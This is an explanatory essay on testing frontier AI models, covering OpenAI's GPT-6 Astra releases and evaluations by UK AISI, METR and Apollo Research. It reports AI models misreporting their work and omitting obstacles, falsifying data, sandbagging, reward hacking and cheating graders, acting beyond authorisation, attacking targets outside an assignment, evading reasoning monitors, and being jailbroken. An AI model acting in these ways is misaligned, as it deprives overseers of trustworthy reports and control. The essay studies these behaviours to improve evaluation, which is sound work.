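# Testing frontier AI models before and after release

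## How is a frontier model tested before release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In 2026 the best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models. People use them to write, to program and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train these models on a very large body of data rather than programming each ability, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do. That may include things nobody asked for, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems.

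Testing before release lets a developer find this out while it still has the model to itself. Release means making a model available outside the company, whether to selected customers or to everyone. Afterwards, the developer can restrict the model, or withdraw it if it runs on the developer's own computers, but cannot undo what people have already done with it. No uniform set of rules governs the testing, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company published a good deal about the work while doing it.

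### What evaluations measure

An evaluation is a planned test of a model. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model can do at its best. Others measure its tendency to misbehave. A third group measures the strength of its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer puts in place against harmful use or behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has an example of each.

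To measure capability, OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. A model can also get a perfect score because its training data contained the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were made public only between June and August 2026. On this test, too, Astra ran code of its choosing far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

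OpenAI tested for misbehaviour by running the hardest tasks from another hacking evaluation in a simulated environment and checking whether the model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried this in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement two days later, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Sol's rate at 48 percent on what seems to be a version of the same test.) A model can be very able to break in but little inclined to do so, or the reverse.

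Safeguard tests most resemble ordinary security work. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request or try to get the model to ignore its restrictions, and count how often the model refuses. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate of this kind can make a model look safer than it is, since a determined attacker will try more than once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore also describes a stricter measure, in which an attacking program gets *n* attempts and the defence counts as successful only if the model gives no harmful help in any of them. If a model withstood 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, it would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of withstanding a hundred in a row.

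A developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing needs to limit who can use it and how, while one that finds bad behaviour needs to train the model further or withhold it. OpenAI faced both situations in the second half of 2026.

### From training to release

The developer first trains the model on large, filtered datasets. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. OpenAI's models also learn in this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Testers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of why a model did something.

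During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Much of the testing before release uses these checkpoints because the final model does not yet exist. The developer can use the results to adjust the remaining training or the safeguards. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides whether to release the model.

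Developers usually start using a model internally well before release, and the most capable models must now pass tests first. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends) before staff could use it. The company then restricted its use for an initial period before making it widely available internally as a programming assistant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

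The main body of tests ranges from cheap and fast to slow and expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, set out its methods in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from its first years:

- Automated question sets cover the most ground. A second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote, and human scores serve to calibrate the grader.
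- In agent evaluations the model gets tools and works through a task of many steps. A common format is to hide a "flag" somewhere in a computer system and see whether the model can capture it, which makes scoring automatic.
- In red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and search for ways to make it fail or cause harm. This goes deeper, but testers usually try each scenario only once.
- Human uplift studies compare people who do a task with the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They come closest to the question that matters for misuse, and they take the most time.

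UK AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called its ideal rather than its settled practice. A light, automated round would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A surprising result would trigger a standard round, with manual work and one to two weeks of testing. A large jump in capability would trigger an elevated round lasting several weeks.

In all of these methods, the result depends partly on the tester's effort. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance, or the worst behaviour, that a model can produce. A tester may reword the prompt, train the model further on similar tasks, or improve the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and the chance to try again. Safeguards make elicitation harder because when a model refuses a question about pathogens, the tester learns little about how well it could have answered. Developers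 therefore often give testers two versions of a model, one with safeguards and one without.

Some pre-release tests draw on how people use the developer's earlier models. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from conversations that resemble difficult cases in real use, where its existing models did not respond well. The company warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not measure how often a model errs in ordinary traffic. The benchmarks are useful for comparing a new model with an old one.

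After testing, the developer weighs the results and decides whether to release the model. For the most serious risks, developers tie this decision to a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds named High and Critical. The developer publishes a system card with the release, reporting on the tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a later model, covers topics including training data, internal use, biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, the model's capacity to improve AI systems, and safeguards. Developers can revise what they reported after release. Within four weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had qualified its claims about alignment and corrected a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

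### Who does the testing

The developer does most of the testing, because it has the model first, along with the computing power and the staff who know how the model was made. Private evaluators add specialised knowledge and a second opinion. For example, METR measures how long a task a model can complete by itself, SecureBio tests biological capabilities, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026). These institutes can draw on knowledge of national security threats that private testers lack.

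OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways outsiders contribute to testing. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early saved version of the model. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's work instead of repeating it. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The test involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few outside bodies have the equipment for that. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. In the third form, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. For example, a panel invented biological scenarios for GPT-5 and scored how much its guidance would help a novice.

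Organised pre-release testing did not exist when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. This was an early staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and checks for harm between them. Developers have since adapted the approach. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model for which OpenAI supported independent evaluations of early saved versions before release.

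In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed on a plan for safety testing. Under the plan, published as the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), developers remained responsible for devising and conducting tests. Governments recognised their increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", with a focus on capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Models were to be tested both before and after release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit.

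The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) refers to "state-led testing" before release, but the agreed text is looser and only has governments ensure that someone does the testing, within their own laws. Neither document gives a government the power to stop a release. Some participants proposed "gates" that a model would have to pass. They wanted each model presumed dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. The summit listed that idea for later meetings.

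### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

Once a developer has test results, it can release the model, release it with limits, delay it, or not release it. OpenAI's decisions on two models in the second half of 2026 cover this range.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached only High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats the two conditions in the company's framework, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish when given only a general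 goal.

OpenAI acted before it had proof. It had drawn its conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts, and it immediately paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and said it would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, because the company would have lost some weeks if the suspicion had been wrong, while an unguarded model with such abilities could have done serious harm inside the company's own network.

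In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new standard. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The large run restarted on 28 August.

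On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level, partly because of the benchmark scores. Experts had also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built one chain of attacks that escaped the browser and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a web file. It built another that gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI said in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

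The release followed on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and over the next days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. It was a normal, broad release for most purposes, but hacking uses were restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would review code for security and repair flaws but would not, for example, write a demonstration attack. Advanced cyber work was at first open only to a small group of testers, with trusted defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse and stop long-running tasks, even ones unrelated to security.

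Outside evaluators had also tested Astra, and OpenAI included their results in the system card. These were less clear-cut than OpenAI's own. UK AISI gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a fully simulated environment. In some runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, for instance by inventing identities to win the trust of software developers and slip malicious code into their project. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behavior.

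Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence of good behaviour, because the testing time was short and the model's reasoning often referred to being tested.

OpenAI's bait test had produced no bad behaviour, while UK AISI's produced some in about one run in eight when the instructions left room for it. The two tests differ in design, so the results do not contradict each other, but they do show why a second tester is worth having. OpenAI itself judged that the remaining risk was acceptable. It had also written the threshold, run the tests that led to the designation, built the safeguards and assessed whether they were enough.

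### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but on 28 September it dropped that plan because of the model's behaviour. Internal tests had found more deception than in the previous model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission and, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, used external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

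The failure came with an improvement, as GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a difficult task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between the two, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports: a model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there to keep it within its permitted scope. Safeguards like those OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor remedy. A product can still be good when most customers don't get its hacking skills, but an assistant for long unsupervised tasks is hard to sell if its reports on its own work are unreliable.

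OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that the model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported. In early tests, the new model resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals.

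One of the remaining faults resembles the reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reports on its work. OpenAI said it was investigating the causes, and released the model anyway. Outsiders can at least check a decision about the Critical threshold against a published definition. For honesty about completed work, Jain spoke only of a bar, and OpenAI itself judged that GPT-6.1 Astra fell below it and that GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough.

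## How much can a test before release show?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra largely because of test results, so it matters how much such results can show. A score measures how a model performs in a particular setup. Early evaluations used a simple one, in which a tester put a question to the model as a user would and someone judged the answer. Today's models carry out long tasks with tools, and their success also depends on the harness and on how much text they are allowed to write.

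The same model can have several correct scores, depending on how it is run. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, from April 2026, but it uses extra computing power to work on a problem along several lines at once. OpenAI generally used GPT-5.5's safety results for both, and tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could significantly change the risk.

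### Three claims that need different tests

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, separates three claims a test may support: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, and whether its safeguards hold.

To find out what a model can do at its best, testers should give it the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. Even a small difference in the harness can change the results substantially. When GPT-5.5 attacked OpenAI's simulated computer networks, it did better with a harness that used compaction, which preserves relevant context as a session grows long. A tester whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own programming agent, because customers are likely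 to use the models that way.

To compare models, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness for all models or a small set chosen in advance. This makes the comparison fair, but some models may perform below their best. Ideally, testers would build a separate harness for every model and task, but OpenAI considers this currently impractical.

To find out whether safeguards hold, testers should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could manage. UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many forbidden requests. It drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The testers also used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak automatically and kept it in place during long tasks. With simpler prompts, they could have missed how serious the attack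 was. But a tester with far more resources than any likely attacker will overestimate the danger.

OpenAI said the attack took six hours of expert work to develop. It then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The published finding therefore describes the safeguards as they were before those changes.

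A result for one of these claims is poor evidence for another. For example, a model's place in a ranking is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI leaves open a fourth kind of claim, about how a model tends to behave when nobody is trying to misuse it, and says more work is needed on how the harness affects tests of this. The gap is considerable, because this kind of behaviour kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released.

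### A larger budget can reveal a hidden ability

Testers usually limit the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) that a model may use before they count an attempt as a failure. If the limit is too low, the model fails at tasks it could have completed with more tokens. This is a form of under-elicitation, in which a test shows less than the model can do.

UK AISI has measured how a larger token budget affects performance on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Multiplying the budget by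 the same factor brought roughly the same gain each time, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

If performance is still rising when a test ends, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single number. For example, UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the company-network range "The Last Ones", and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

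A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI found this relationship in cybersecurity and software engineering, though it varied a lot between tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing narrow hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked faster at the larger budget, with a trend around 60 percent steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

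More computing power does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an attack, and help little where that feedback is weak or missing. If performance levels off, a tester has better grounds for treating the score as the model's limit, at least with that harness.

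A low success rate can still be worrying if attempts are cheap. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of fifty and each attempt costs 20 dollars. An attacker would then pay 1,000 dollars on average for each success, which may be easily affordable. OpenAI's guide recommends reporting this expected cost where testers can measure success over repeated attempts.

A model's failure on a test can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", UK AISI's industrial range. It warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The following month, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The later success does not prove that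 the earlier test was too weak, because the first version may really have been unable to solve the range. But within weeks, the April result no longer held for every version of Mythos Preview.

### Reward hacking and METR's time horizons

Scores can also be too high. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut the test's designers did not intend, such as looking up the expected answer in a hidden file instead of working it out. METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete provide the clearest evidence of how much reward hacking matters.

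METR calls its measure the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. With the usual logistic curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person the time *t* is

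1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

This figure measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time that a model can work without help. Models usually take several times less time than a person on the tasks they can do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

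METR uses automatic checks and human reviewers to look for reward hacking. According to OpenAI's guide, the first count of GPT-5.4's successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR corrected for them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, was harder still to measure. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment, and any strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

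| What METR does with cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

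It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. For this it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own data and partly on the assumption that this model did not depart from the trend. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication.)

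How often a model cheats also depends on the test. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect the rate. OpenAI reported in GPT-5.6 Sol's system card that the model tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples in UK AISI's hacking tests, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. In one impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at UK AISI. OpenAI suspects that training the model to be more persistent contributed to the behaviour METR saw.

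### What a time horizon leaves out

Time horizon estimates can be unreliable even when models don't cheat. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the task set it was using had few tasks that long. In January 2026, it had already increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack (METR, 2026). These changes shifted the estimates for existing models.

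Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that success on such tasks carries over poorly to ordinary work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models manage much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge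 the work as a whole. A time horizon can therefore underestimate what a model could do on self-contained tasks with a larger budget and still overestimate how useful it would be in an office.

METR extended its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some requiring judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful.

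### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. This recognition, real or apparent, is called evaluation awareness. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow the rules only while it appears to be under observation.

Sandbagging has already occurred in tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 for the same behaviour in situations where the model could see that a high score might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. In the main test, the model had an incentive to score below 50 percent.

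GPT-5.5 answered 99.6 percent of the questions in that test correctly, and 100 percent in two variants of a simpler one. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type. But in 52 percent of the samples where the model had an incentive to fail, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its written reasoning that the model took the situation for a test of its alignment. Without the incentive, the figure was zero. In some samples, the model identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception.

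Apollo's experiment is good evidence that an incentive of this kind does not automatically make GPT-5.5 underperform. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it believed the incentive was real, since it may have answered correctly because it suspected a test of its honesty. The 52 percent figure does not show that this suspicion changed any answers. It also does not show that the model was hiding an ability or had bad intentions. Its answers were correct, and the artificial situation may simply have looked artificial.

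The difference between 52 percent and zero suggests that the incentive itself revealed that the scenario was a test. Testers cannot remove this clue without also removing the temptation they want to study. Making the rest of the test more realistic may help, but only up to a point.

Apollo found signs that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised it was being tested in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model might have recognised fewer tests, or it might have written about them less often, so the lower rate does not settle whether awareness affected the results. In around 70 percent of samples from one sandbagging test, the newer model was also completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. A model that tries to please testers but guesses wrongly what they are measuring could distort a result in any direction.

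Anthropic tries to avoid depending on a model's written reasoning by examining its internal activity. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its size.

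A simple way to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to run the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate for Fable 5.2 could partly reflect how recognisable the tests are.

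This matters for comparisons such as the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking rates over 25 scenarios range from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The high rate shows that Gemini 3.8 Flash often takes shortcuts in such scenarios. The low rate is harder to interpret, because OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found the newer model better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, according to the system card passages that thezvi quotes.

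METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Taken alone, this argument would mean that a developer could never get good news from a test. METR's answer is that checking for such concealment requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release does not provide.

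In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Besides running fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour.

### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard measure of programming ability, and OpenAI used tests of this kind to track risks under its Preparedness Framework. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model is given a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts remove bad problems from an older one.

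OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because an earlier model, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The hidden tests often required details that the problem description did not mention. One problem required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description did not include.

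About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, which is a rough ceiling on honest scores. The best published score was 80.9 percent. The benchmark therefore had almost no room left to measure improvement in the strongest models, though developers could still have used it to compare weaker ones.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models had seen test material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that came from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of the original problems or solutions from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification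 number.

Tests that are too strict lower a score, while contamination raises it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and they affect models differently depending on their training data.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers counted 249. Some of the tests accepted incomplete repairs. Scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent leaves about 144 tasks unsolved, so even by the lower count, at least 56 broken tasks must have counted as solved. Part of the rise may therefore not reflect better programming.

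### Strong and weak evidence

Despite these faults, some test results are hard to dispute. When GPT-6 Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser, OpenAI knew the model was capable of this, regardless of the test's budget or whether the model knew it was being tested. A model cannot fake a working attack, but testers still need to rule out that it found the answer in its training data or tricked the scoring. To check, they can read what the model did in the successful run and repeat the task with fresh material, as OpenAI did by using recently published browser flaws.

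A demonstrated failure is also strong evidence. One working universal jailbreak proves that the safeguards tested can fail, however many other attacks they stopped. Interpreting bad behaviour in a test requires a little more caution, because a model might do something in an obvious simulation that it would not do in a real system. The behaviour still gives the developer a specific fault to investigate.

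Not finding a capability or failure is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the result depends on how well the testers searched. For example, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. The best jailbreak from that search initially succeeded in 10 percent of hacking tasks, and in none after further changes to the safeguards. But specialists at UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one they reported, and UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

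Testers can make a negative result more convincing. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. Testers can also use several harnesses and check whether the model's behaviour changes when they make the test more or less obvious. This work takes time that outside evaluators often do not have, and even a thorough test may miss a rare failure.

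The decision to release a model depends heavily on this weaker kind of evidence. A few successful attacks can prove that a model has crossed a threshold. To release it without the stricter safeguards, the developer has to conclude that the model cannot carry out such attacks, and a low score supports that conclusion only to the extent that the testers tried to raise it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes UK AISI's caution that no single benchmark result is "a precise measure of AI capability". OpenAI allowed for this uncertainty when it restricted GPT-6 Astra before it had proof that the model had crossed a threshold.

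## Can a model be fully tested only by ordinary users?

Testers can always keep searching for failures, but no team tries as many things as the public does. People send language models billions of queries a day, many for purposes the developer never thought of. Some developers therefore argue that they can learn certain things about a model only once people are using it.

The weak form of the argument is that some failures appear only in wide use, so a developer has to keep looking for them after release. The strong form is that only wide use really tests a model, so a developer could shorten or skip tests before release.

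### Who has made the argument

OpenAI holds the weak form of this view. Its post *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI said it could not predict all the ways people would benefit from its models or abuse them, so it considered learning from real-world use a critical part of making them safer. The post also reports that OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, and calls for regulation to ensure that developers carry out rigorous evaluations.

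OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* goes a little further, claiming that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI expects AI to improve gradually and believes the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one. The document still describes tests both before and after release.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises a roundtable at the Bletchley summit chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Participants noted that models would be able to connect to other systems, and that the number of possible combinations would make the outcomes hard to anticipate before release. They still said that the promise of benefits was no reason to "skip or rush" testing.

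Microsoft came closest to claiming that only ordinary users can fully test a model. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reported that in February 2023 the company's new Bing chatbot confessed love to a user, accused someone of lying and got stuck repeating phrases. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that "the only way to improve a product like this" was to have people use it, and that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". But this claim was about improving a product, and "solely" implies that some of the work can be done in the lab. Two months later, Microsoft (2023) described how it had also worked to identify, measure and reduce potential harms before the release.

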